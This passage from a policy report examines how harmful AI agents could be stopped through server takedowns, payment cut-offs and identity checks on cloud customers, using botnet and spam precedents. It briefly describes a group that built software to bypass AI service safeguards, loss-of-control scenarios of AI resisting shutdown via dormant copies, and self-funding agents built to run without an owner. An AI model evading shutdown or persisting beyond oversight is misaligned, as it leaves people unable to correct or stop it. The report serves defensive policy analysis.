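The first three rows cover a common booter attack, in which the attacker tricks other people's servers into sending large replies to the victim. NETSCOUT's data showed no significant change in attacks that used a different internet protocol. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 39 per cent figure runs from about 3 to 62 per cent. In every count the effect lasted six weeks at most, and because attacks often dip around Christmas, even that may overstate the takedown's effect. The second wave had no significant effect on any count. Some of the researchers had helped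 the police to monitor and rank the booters beforehand, which makes their modest conclusion more credible.

Two other findings bear on agents. After the seizures, one customer's software kept requesting three-hour attacks on a few victims, at times hundreds of times a day, but the requests did nothing because the booter no longer existed. Vu and colleagues think this customer was probably a reseller who had not noticed the takedown. They also describe an earlier British campaign that used search adverts to warn people looking for booters that using them was a crime. It cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for the six months it ran, while attacks elsewhere increased. Many booter users wrongly believe the service is legal, and a warning is more likely to work on them than on committed criminals.

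### Storm-2139 and stolen model access

To protect a model API, Microsoft has since used the legal method it developed against botnets. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, the company discovered in late July 2024 that thieves were using its customers' Azure OpenAI API keys to produce illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

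Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote software to get around the service's safeguards. Providers adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels. Users generated prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in the Eastern District of Virginia in December 2024, about five months after discovering the thefts. The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let the company seize a website the group depended on. The lawsuit also gave Microsoft access to discovery, the process by which a party can demand records from others. In a proposed amended complaint, Microsoft said it had identified one defendant through investigation and discovery, and that this person controlled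 a website, the software's source code and stolen keys. By February 2025 the company had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more in the United States.

The seizure and the publication of the court papers alarmed the group. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and people in the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft takes this as evidence of a strong deterrent effect, but it has not published the number of stolen keys in use before and after the seizure, so there is no clear evidence that the members stopped.

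For harmful agents, the identifications are the more useful result. As Anthropic's cases showed, a stolen key leads investigators to another victim. The lawsuit let Microsoft demand information beyond its own account records from companies that had dealt with the thieves. But Microsoft could justify the expense because its own customers were the victims and one group was supplying many users.

### Hosts that refuse to cooperate

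Most takedowns depend on hosting companies and domain registrars that obey court orders. Bulletproof hosts are hosting companies whose customers pay them to ignore abuse reports and legal demands. Intelligence Community News' *NSA shares guidance on bulletproof hosting providers risk mitigation* describes them as failing to deal in good faith with legal processes or victims' complaints. They often operate from countries whose authorities are unlikely to help foreign police.

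McColo's disconnection showed that an uncooperative host can be taken offline by persuading the networks that connect it to cut it off. In 2025 governments tried sanctions, which make it illegal for companies in the sanctioning countries to do business with a host. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that supplied affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group, and two of its administrators. The United States sanctioned the Aeza Group on 1 July. In November the three countries sanctioned Media Land, based in St Petersburg, and the same action covered Hypercore, a British company that Aeza had used to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions. Aeza's response suggests that sanctions raised its costs and forced it to reorganise, but did not put it out of business.

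Nine government agencies from six countries published joint advice in CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* on 19 November 2025. The advice is for internet providers and network defenders, who are not legally required to follow it. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the measures include identifying malicious internet addresses better, watching traffic more closely, and using targeted filtering to limit disruption to lawful systems. Targeting matters because blocking all of a host's addresses also cuts off any lawful customers who share them.

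NCSC New Zealand's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), another edition of the guidance, adds that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell machines stolen or leased from legitimate companies, which may not know this is happening. An abuse report about a harmful agent could therefore reach a legitimate cloud host that has only a reseller's name on file. That host can still switch off the server, but it may not learn who the operator is, and the reseller can offer the operator another machine.

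An agent moved to a bulletproof host still sends its requests to a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, unless it runs an open-weight model or goes through a relay. The provider can reject the operator's API key whether or not the host cooperates.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Stopping a single agent should be easier than stopping a botnet. Rustock's spam came from computers in homes and offices whose owners were victims, and no company could switch them all off. A private agent normally runs on one server with one paying customer, and the host can suspend it without a court order. An agent also leaves much less to clean up. Conficker lasted for years because people kept using their infected computers for other things, but a host shuts down a forgotten agent's server once the bill goes unpaid.

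Paying for a server does not always reveal who operates it. The people who controlled the Rustock botnet paid ordinary American hosting companies for servers, yet after seizing those servers Microsoft still had to offer a reward for their names.

Cutting an agent off from its model is like cutting a botnet off from its command-and-control server, because in both cases the software on the machine stops receiving instructions. The model provider could in principle copy the Coreflood method by replying with a command that shuts down the agent. But this would run an unrequested command on a customer's machine, and the FBI obtained a court order before doing something similar. Rejecting the key achieves much of the same result with less legal risk.

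An agent's operator can recover more easily than most botnet controllers. Rebuilding a spam botnet means regaining contact with thousands of machines or infecting new ones. An operator with a recent backup can restore an agent on another host within the hour, faster than the booters' median of 19 hours. The booters' most lasting loss was their customers, and a private agent has none. Its operator might lose an established GitHub account or some stored memory, a much smaller loss. If the operator is determined, suspending one server may therefore give the victim less relief than the six weeks that followed the booter seizures.

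The harder problem is that lawful agents look the same as harmful ones. The Rustock botnet had no legitimate use, so defenders could block every machine that contacted its servers with little risk to innocent users. A court could not sensibly order the shutdown of every server running OpenClaw. The nearest precedent is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security professionals use to test networks and criminals use to attack them. In 2023 its owner, together with Microsoft and a health-sector group, obtained a court order against servers hosting unlicensed copies. The order could separate criminals from lawful users because paying customers had no reason to use an unlicensed copy. OpenClaw is free, and harmful and harmless operators install the same version, so investigators have to judge each agent by what it does.

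Takedown mistakes can affect many people. In 2014 Microsoft took control of 22 domain names belonging to No-IP, whose service some malware operators were abusing. No-IP said the seizure cut off millions of innocent users, and Microsoft returned the names within days. A court or a group of companies could do similar harm by acting against an aggregator or a small cloud host because some of its customers ran harmful agents.

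Botnets also differ from individual agents in scale. Microsoft investigated Waledac for months before going to court, which was reasonable for a botnet of tens of thousands of machines but would be excessive for one agent that harasses one volunteer. Takedowns suit shared services that many harmful agents depend on, such as a rental business like RedVDS or a seller of stolen model keys like Storm-2139.

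### Who would coordinate

Botnet takedowns brought together courts, a few large companies and a loose network of volunteers and non-profits, but no law gave any of them overall responsibility. Courts could order domain registries and hosts to act. Microsoft had lawyers, could see infected Windows machines and had a commercial reason to protect its customers. Shadowserver, university researchers and informal groups supplied data and ran the replacement servers.

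Some of this arrangement would carry over to agents. In several cases judges have appointed a court monitor, who oversees the case after the first order and lets Microsoft act quickly against new infrastructure without starting again. The monitor in one case against a Chinese espionage group served from December 2021 until June 2025. Such an order could work against a malicious operator who keeps moving an agent from host to host. Another useful precedent is Microsoft's June 2026 action against two malicious programs, Amadey and StealC, which had separate developers but relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft treated both as part of one conspiracy under US racketeering law. According to its court notice, Microsoft obtained a restraining order and asked for an injunction requiring registries and registrars to transfer or disable the domain names and preserve the associated material. Preserving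 evidence would matter for agents too, since the transcripts on a deleted server may be the only full record of what the operator asked for.

Seizing domain names would be less effective against AI agents, however. Botnets and booters need addresses that infected machines or customers can find, and a few registries control those addresses, but an agent can work without a domain name. A coordinator would instead have to get the cloud host, the model provider and the websites where the agent holds accounts to act together, and those companies may be in different countries.

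Published proposals for coordinated shutdowns mostly address much larger dangers. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs that companies or governments set up in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a falling stock market. For an AI system that actively resists, he recommends a planned escalation, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, electricity. He warns that the threat must be removed before services are restored, because a system might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

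The botnet evidence supports the warning about copies. Rustock's controllers used McColo's few hours back online to recover their botnet, and Emotet returned through machines that another botnet still controlled. The stronger measures would be far too much for an agent on a $5 server, but a small circuit breaker could be practical. For example, a model provider could pause a key when its use suddenly jumps, until the customer confirms the activity. A malicious operator could simply confirm, but the pause would help a careless one, and a false alarm would do little harm.

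*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. Its plans rely mainly on tracking and controlling the specialised chips in large data centres. The paper describes several of the necessary tools as technologically immature, including ways to monitor consumer computers. Control over the chips could affect private agents indirectly, because the hosted models run on them, but governments could not use it to pick out one harmful agent's requests among the millions of lawful ones a provider handles.

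*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to the everyday problem. It describes the open internet as an environment with no central governing authority, where the controls available over an agent are increasingly beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed it. But it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents involved, and it does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. It therefore largely leaves out cases where a private operator's agent harms another private person.

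A model provider or large cloud host is the most likely to take Microsoft's place, at least where its own customers or keys are involved. It would have less reason to act when someone who isn't its customer is harmed through a rival's service. A non-profit such as Shadowserver could help in some of those cases by receiving evidence from victims and passing it to the right host and provider, as it already does with lists of exposed machines. It would need money, staff, and clear rules for when a complaint is strong enough to pass on. It would also need legal standing, or partners, to go to court when a company refused to help.

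The work would have to continue after a successful operation. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), an account by researchers who study booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), argues that repeated action can keep such a market unstable even if it never eliminates it, and that driving away casual users would be a success. The researchers visited 207 booters every Monday for two years to follow the market. Private agents are not as easy to find, because they don't advertise for customers as booters do.

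## Whether cutting off payments stops abuse

Freezing the assets of the Mega-D botnet's owners in 2008 did not stop it from sending spam. Researchers later found that a better place to interrupt spammers' income was the bank that collects card payments for the seller. Spam for pills or fake watches makes money only if customers can pay, and most pay by card, so the seller needs such a bank. The operator of a harmful agent, by contrast, is usually a customer who pays for a server and a model, and may never collect money from anyone.

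### Buying from spammers to find their banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the businesses behind nearly a billion web addresses that appeared in spam between August and October 2010. They focused on adverts for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and found 45 sales programmes behind them. A programme typically supplied the shops' web pages, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid spammers a commission.

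The researchers then attempted to buy the goods 120 times, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76 purchases, and 56 went through to final payment. The card issuer's records showed the seller's bank for each authorised purchase. Only 13 banks appeared, and three handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That percentage is based on how much spam advertised each programme, not on sales. It also assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

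Domain names were fairly concentrated too, since one registrar had supplied almost 40 per cent of those advertised, but banks were a better target because they were harder to replace. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and a virtual server from a bulletproof host as little as $30 a month. To collect card payments, however, a seller needed a merchant account, and few banks would knowingly open one for such a risky business. Some middlemen specialised in these customers, but the researchers found none that would provide an account in under five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

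### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect the customer's bank to the seller's, and their contracts forbid illegal sales. Krebs on Security (2012) describes how they enforce this. When the network receives a complaint, it warns the seller's bank of a possible fine. Unless the bank disputes the complaint, it has to prevent further sales of that kind or face rising fines.

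In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases and complaining in large numbers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) used these complaints to test whether the approach worked. Over two years the researchers completed 429 purchases from 40 programmes selling medicines or pirated software, and compared them with records of about 170 complaints. All but a few of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

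| Goods | Complaint about the account | Accounts that went out of use | Next purchase went through the same bank | Next purchase went through another bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Sellers who faced a complaint rarely stayed with the same bank. Moving was expensive because banks in this trade commonly held back 10 per cent of a seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money too. McCoy and colleagues estimate that the loss often exceeded $1 million. But most sellers found another bank. Complaints were associated with a higher failure rate only for software, and that finding is based on just 16 accounts. Brand owners also chose which sellers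 to complain about, so those sellers may have differed from the others from the start.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for the difference between the two trades. One software manufacturer complained about every programme selling its products, and again each time one found a new account. Several programmes closed, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the business. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable.

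Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products but kept selling other companies', because only the brand owner had the right to complain. Some pharmacies tried to screen out investigators by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents, which also put off real customers. One advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders were now going through. Others disguised what they were selling. Banks label each card payment with the seller's type of business, and the share of pharmacy payments with the wrong label rose from about a tenth in 2010 to almost half. A few sellers who lost card payments turned to PayPal, money transfers or Bitcoin, apparently without much success. McCoy (2016) later reported that dishonest payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, which made accounts harder to trace.

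### Why the method fits an agent's operator badly

Investigators could find a spammer's bank by buying something, because the spammer was the seller. When an operator rents a server by card, the seller is the cloud host. A complaint to Visa about MJ Rathbun would have put pressure on the host's bank, and through it on the host, which has many innocent customers. The host could have closed the operator's account much faster, without involving a bank.

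The operator's bank could cancel the card, but it sees only a small monthly charge from a hosting company, not what the server does. A victim like Shambaugh cannot know which bank to contact. The operator can also switch to another card. And if the agent runs on a stolen model key, as in the ShinyHunters case, the bill for the model goes to the key's owner.

Payment records are more useful for identifying the operator. Once a victim has traced an agent to a host, police or a court can ask the host for the card details and then ask the bank for the cardholder's name. How reliable that name is depends on the bank's identity checks.

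An agent can also have its own money, which it spends on services or earns from customers. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, normally one US dollar. Computers around the world keep a shared public record of transfers, called a blockchain. Anyone who has a wallet's secret key can authorise payments from it.

### Paying with a web request

The x402 protocol lets software pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that web engineers set aside in the 1990s and that went almost unused for over 20 years. The US cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived the code in May 2025, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that the non-profit Linux Foundation now governs the protocol.

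When an agent requests a service that costs, for example, two cents, the service replies with code 402, the price, the payment methods it accepts and a wallet address. The agent's software signs a payment with its wallet key and sends the request again. The service delivers once the payment has been checked. Most services leave the checking to a company called a facilitator, which also submits the transfer to the blockchain. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the facilitator never holds the money, and the buyer needs a wallet but no account or password.

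A host that rented out servers for cryptocurrency might know only its customer's wallet address, which would give police less information than a card payment does. But the transfers are public, so investigators could trace the money back through earlier wallets, perhaps to an exchange where somebody gave a name when buying the tokens.

USDC, a stablecoin issued by the US company Circle, accounts for 99.6 per cent of the value of x402 payments, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs. Most of the activity is on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. The Bitcoin-focused site TFTC points out that every such payment therefore depends on both companies, although supporters describe the system as needing nobody's permission.

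The table shows what the parties to a payment can do. The first two rows cover an operator paying by card, and the others cover an agent paying in stablecoins.

| Party | What it sees | What it can refuse or freeze | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | The seller, its type of business, the amount and both banks | A seller's access to card payments, by putting pressure on the seller's bank | The seller is the host, not the operator |
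| Operator's bank | The account holder's name and every charge | The card or the whole account | A payment for a harmful agent's server looks ordinary |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer between wallet addresses, and the names of its direct customers | Its own tokens at any address | An address does not show who owns it |
| Wallet provider | The wallet's payments and its own customer's details | Payments from wallets whose keys it controls | It usually can't stop payments if the operator alone holds the key |
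| Facilitator | Each payment it checks | Any payment it is asked to pass on | A seller can use another facilitator or none |

Circle, which issues USDC, has the strongest power to stop payments in it. It can blocklist an address, which then can neither send nor receive USDC. Circle did this in August 2022, freezing about $75,000, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. A freeze can be a serious loss for a criminal who keeps large sums in one place, but an agent with $20 in its wallet would lose only that, and its operator could give it a new wallet. According to Coinbase's documentation, sellers can also accept many other tokens, including ones that no company can freeze.

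Wallet providers can set spending limits in advance, which is more useful with careless operators. Circle's *Meet Steve* (2026) describes giving eight agents USDC wallets and letting them bet on the last three matches of the football World Cup. The agents paid for data and placed bets without asking anyone, and none exceeded its spending limit or could raise it. The limits protected the owners' money, but they would not have helped the stranger who lost her place in a gym class, because Andrew's agent spent no money to remove her. Circle says it does not verify, screen or monitor the agents that use its tools.

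### How much agents really pay

Published totals for x402 payments are a poor guide to how many agents cover their own costs. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21 per cent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. In another 64 per cent, buyer and seller belonged to the same linked group, which could be a deliberate attempt to inflate the totals or a company's internal bookkeeping. Only 15 per cent went to someone with no visible link to the payer.

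Inflating the numbers is cheap because the facilitator pays the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees. They estimate the value of independent trade at between $187,861, the amount they could show had reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be artificial. The upper figure includes payments by people's ordinary scripts as well as by agents.

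Hodge tried to separate payments by agents from payments by scripts. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed the suspicious ones, which left $25.6 million. He judged that 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. His test treats a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, so it misses agents that use a single service. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger total for August alone because it counts every payment with the same technical form. Almost all of that money passed through one service for moving funds between blockchains, and agents accounted for a tiny share.

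The problems that make agents' payments hard to measure also make enforcement hard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in that way. Circle therefore could not single out agents' payments even if a government asked it to. Hodge notes that banks' usual warning signs don't help much either, because agents' payments are too small to trigger limits on value and so frequent that they exceed almost any limit on number. FintecDaily, citing the tracing company Chainalysis, reports that 87 per cent of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less.

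### Automaton, an agent meant to pay for itself

In February 2026 the programmer Sigil Wen released Automaton, open-source agent software designed to earn the money for its own server. Conway Research, the project behind it, describes the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, the program checks its wallet each time it wakes up, cuts its spending when the balance is low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and model access from a related service, Conway Cloud, which accepts stablecoins and requires no account or proof of identity.

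If this worked, an abandoned agent could keep running for years after its owner's card expired, with nobody in charge. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that such agents "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". The software developer Nader Dabit replied that such experiments were in the spirit of cryptocurrency, where most progress had come from people building strange things before anyone saw the point of them.

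There is little evidence that it has worked. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports his claim that thousands of copies were running and checking GitHub for updates. That would show that people had installed the software, not that the agents were earning anything. Wen was vague about which ways of making money had succeeded. He also said he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. By his account, he was paying for at least some of the agents' servers himself.

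In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis claims to be an agent that had paid for its own computing on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. That is less than ten days, and nobody appears to have verified the claim. Better-documented experiments suggest that earning a living is possible but hard for an agent. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its offices, with people doing the physical work. The shop eventually began to make money after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite that agent, which approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Circle's betting agents finished with a little over $10,000 between them, but Circle doesn't say how much they started with.

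Small automated services also seem to earn little. Ling and colleagues matched Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services on Base to 811 wallets that could receive payments. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total, which would not cover one month of a server that rents for $5 a month.

Automaton is also less independent than its slogan suggests. According to a description carried by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Conway's closed-source server handles the accounting and checks the payments. If Conway switched off that server, agents that relied on it could no longer pay for anything through it. Conway itself depends on a supplier for its machines, and Wen was paying for capacity by credit card, like any other customer.

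### Schemes for identifying agents that shop

Card networks and technology companies have built systems that let shops recognise an agent buying on a customer's behalf. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives a registered agent its own payment credential in place of the customer's card number. Visa followed in October with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which has approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from other automated visitors.

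*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) groups Visa's scheme with x402 and two other protocols. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that a user authorised the purchase. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and its partner Tempo, lets software pay for services directly. The blockchain-data company Dune explains that a user can approve a spending limit once and let the agent make many small payments within it. Visa has contributed a version of this protocol for cards.

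These schemes help honest customers and shops. If an agent buys 40 pairs of shoes instead of four, a signed record of the customer's instructions could settle who was at fault. But the schemes only cover agents whose operators enrol them, and only when the agent buys something. An operator planning break-ins can rent a server with an ordinary card and never register the agent, and MJ Rathbun's attack involved no purchase.

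Payment law applies to agents' purchases, although it doesn't mention agents. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires two forms of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, for most online payments that a customer starts. An operator typically passes this check when adding a card to a host's website, and later monthly charges can go through without a new check. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but not if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made the transfer. It is unclear whether that exception covers giving a card to software, because the rule was written for people.

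The US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or seize tokens in response to a lawful order. The EU's Transfer of Funds Regulation requires cryptocurrency companies to pass on the names of the payer and payee with each transfer. It does not apply to transfers that involve no such company, so an agent with its own wallet can pay a service's own wallet without a name attached.

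### Where payment pressure could still work

An illegal online pharmacy that loses its payment method could lose $1 million and weeks of sales, because it needs thousands of strangers to be able to pay it by card. The same loss hardly matters to an agent's operator, who needs to make only one or two small payments a month. FintecDaily gives two cents as a typical price for a single question to a model. At that rate, an agent that ran 48 times a day and sent the model one question each time would cost about $29 a month, plus $5 for the server. A free or cheaper model would cost less.

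Some harmful agents do have to collect money. A fraudster needs a usable account to receive victims' payments, and an extortionist has to turn a ransom into spendable cash. Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers can interrupt both. They can also interrupt payments to businesses that supply many abusers at once, such as the key seller Storm-2139 and the server rental business RedVDS. These businesses needed a reliable way to take payment from many customers, so investigators could make a test purchase, find the account or wallet that received the money, and ask a bank or issuer to close it. The software campaign suggests that investigators would have to repeat this whenever the seller found a replacement.

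Stablecoin payments have a bottleneck much like the three banks. Circle issues nearly all the tokens used for x402, and one facilitator handles most of the payments on each of the two blockchains that Ling and colleagues studied. But their survey covered 30 facilitators on Base alone, and a seller can switch between them far more easily than a pharmacy can change banks. Sellers will find Circle harder to avoid while customers prefer its token, USDC, though if Circle froze tokens often, abusive sellers would have a reason to ask for another form of payment.

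### Payment companies as judges of lawful conduct

Payment companies have often cut off customers who had broken no law. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) reported that major card companies would stop serving websites that published police photographs and charged people to remove them. Mastercard had also dropped an antisemitic organisation after advocacy groups complained. Few people would defend either customer, but the payment companies were deciding, without a court, which publications could earn money. Sex workers and adult performers have said that banks and payment services closed their accounts, and sometimes kept their money, with no explanation or appeal.

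Officials can also use payment companies to get around legal limits on their power. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements, and both did. A federal appeals court ruled in *Backpage.com v. Dart* that his threats violated the First Amendment. The companies remained free to drop customers on their own initiative.

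Payment companies would face even harder decisions about agents. To act on a complaint about MJ Rathbun's post, a bank would have had to decide whether the post was defamatory or just rude, without being able to check its claims or identify its author. Network attacks are easier to recognise, but the evidence is in the victim's logs and the host's traffic records, which a bank doesn't have. Closing a bank account can also be a disproportionate penalty compared with suspending a server, because it may leave the customer unable to pay the rent.

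## Know-your-customer rules and how well identity checks work

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to find out who their customers are, so investigators can trace a card payment to a name. Cloud hosts in the United States have no general duty of this kind. Most ask for little more than an email address and a means of payment, according to comments that companies sent the US Commerce Department. The department has proposed a KYC rule for hosts. India and China already have such rules, and some model API providers have introduced their own checks.

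### The US proposal for cloud hosts

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud hosts. The government was concerned that foreign hackers rented American servers briefly and moved to new ones before investigators could get the records. The department requested comments that September in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) and received 21. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the full proposal on 29 January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

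The proposal names virtual private servers explicitly and includes free trials, so it would cover a $5 server running OpenClaw. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary model API, because the definition requires that customers can run software of their own choosing on the service. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a host would have to collect:

- the customer's full legal name;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
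- payment details, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in or manages the account, with dates and times.

If the customer is a company, the host would also need these details for anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it or has substantial control over it. BIS decided not to require national identification numbers because it considered this too burdensome and unnecessary.

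The host would then have to verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It could check documents, use other methods or combine the two, depending on the risk. It would need a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the accounts of customers it couldn't verify, and a way for honest people to correct mistakes. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Keeping them would help with agents, because a victim may not trace an attack to a host until after the operator has deleted the server.

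The proposal would require hosts to verify only foreign customers. It treats American citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States as US persons, so a hobbyist in Ohio could use a rented server to harass a volunteer in Colorado without the host ever checking the hobbyist's name. The rule would also apply only to American hosts, not their foreign subsidiaries, and many of the exposed OpenClaw panels are with Chinese hosts.

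When a customer rents through a reseller, the host may have only the reseller's name on file. The proposal would require American hosts to make sure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent checks. If a host knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

### An exemption for hosts that look for abuse

A host could avoid the identity checks by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse. The host would have to list warning signs, look for them, respond when it found them and keep the list up to date. The warning signs could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and reports from victims or the police. Responses could range from contacting the customer to closing the account. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether to approve the programme after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and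 intelligence chiefs. Hosts would be more likely to win approval if they cooperated with police investigations and joined a group that shared information about abuse.

For stopping harmful agents, the exemption could be more useful than the main rule. A passport check alone gives a host no reason to suspect anything, but a host that acts on a victim's report can stop an agent without knowing the operator's real name. The two approaches also work well together, because a host that finds abuse will often want to know who is responsible.

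BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate assumed 25 hosts, and the high one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them would not be affected. BIS did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data.

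The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A host that earns $60 a year from a small server would have a strong reason to turn away a customer whose documents looked doubtful.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, he removed the basis for parts of the proposal, including a duty to report foreign customers who train large models. A separate order, which he issued in 2021, called for the identity checks.

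### Objections from hosts, and qualified support

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud hosts and domain registries, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. Its most persuasive objection is that a host can't reliably check only foreigners. Anyone can claim to be American, and the proposal would require hosts to make reasonable efforts to verify the claim. The coalition expected cautious companies to check everyone, which it compared to requiring "a license to use the Internet".

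The coalition also disputed BIS's estimate of about 20 minutes per customer, which the coalition priced at $39. It cited a survey in which each customer review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The comparison is probably unfair, since a bank reviewing a business client may have to examine its owners, its trade and the source of its money. But even $39 is nearly eight months' income from a $5-a-month server. A host would have to raise its prices, automate the check or stop selling such small servers to foreigners.

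The coalition pointed out that more than three years after the executive order, there was still no reliable data on how much harm came from rented American servers or how much identity checks would reduce it. It quoted a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers and could cause friction with allies. The coalition's members would have to pay for the checks, so they have an interest in opposing them. The advisory committee draws its members from the telecommunications and technology industries, so it isn't fully independent either.

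ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American cloud services, but it thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks despite their limitations. They recommended that the department go ahead with only the checks, working with hosts to make them effective but not too expensive, and delay the rules on reporting AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar ones. They also warned that checks by American hosts alone would not keep malicious users off cloud services worldwide, because those users could rent from a company in another country.

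Both sides therefore accept that a determined customer could avoid the rule. They disagree about whether it would still catch enough of the others to be worth the cost, and nobody had measured that. The people likely to give their real names are mostly careless operators, who would often respond to an email anyway. Checks would be most useful for people in between, such as someone who would run an abusive agent anonymously but wouldn't use a false document to do it.

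### Why computing thresholds miss a small server

Another way to limit the burden is to check only customers who rent a great deal of computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed this for companies that rent out AI chips. Once a customer's use passed a threshold, the provider would verify the customer, keep records and tell the government if the customer matched an official high-risk profile. The threshold would be a total number of calculations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill without reading the customer's data. Providers would have to cooperate so that customers could not stay under the threshold by splitting work between them.

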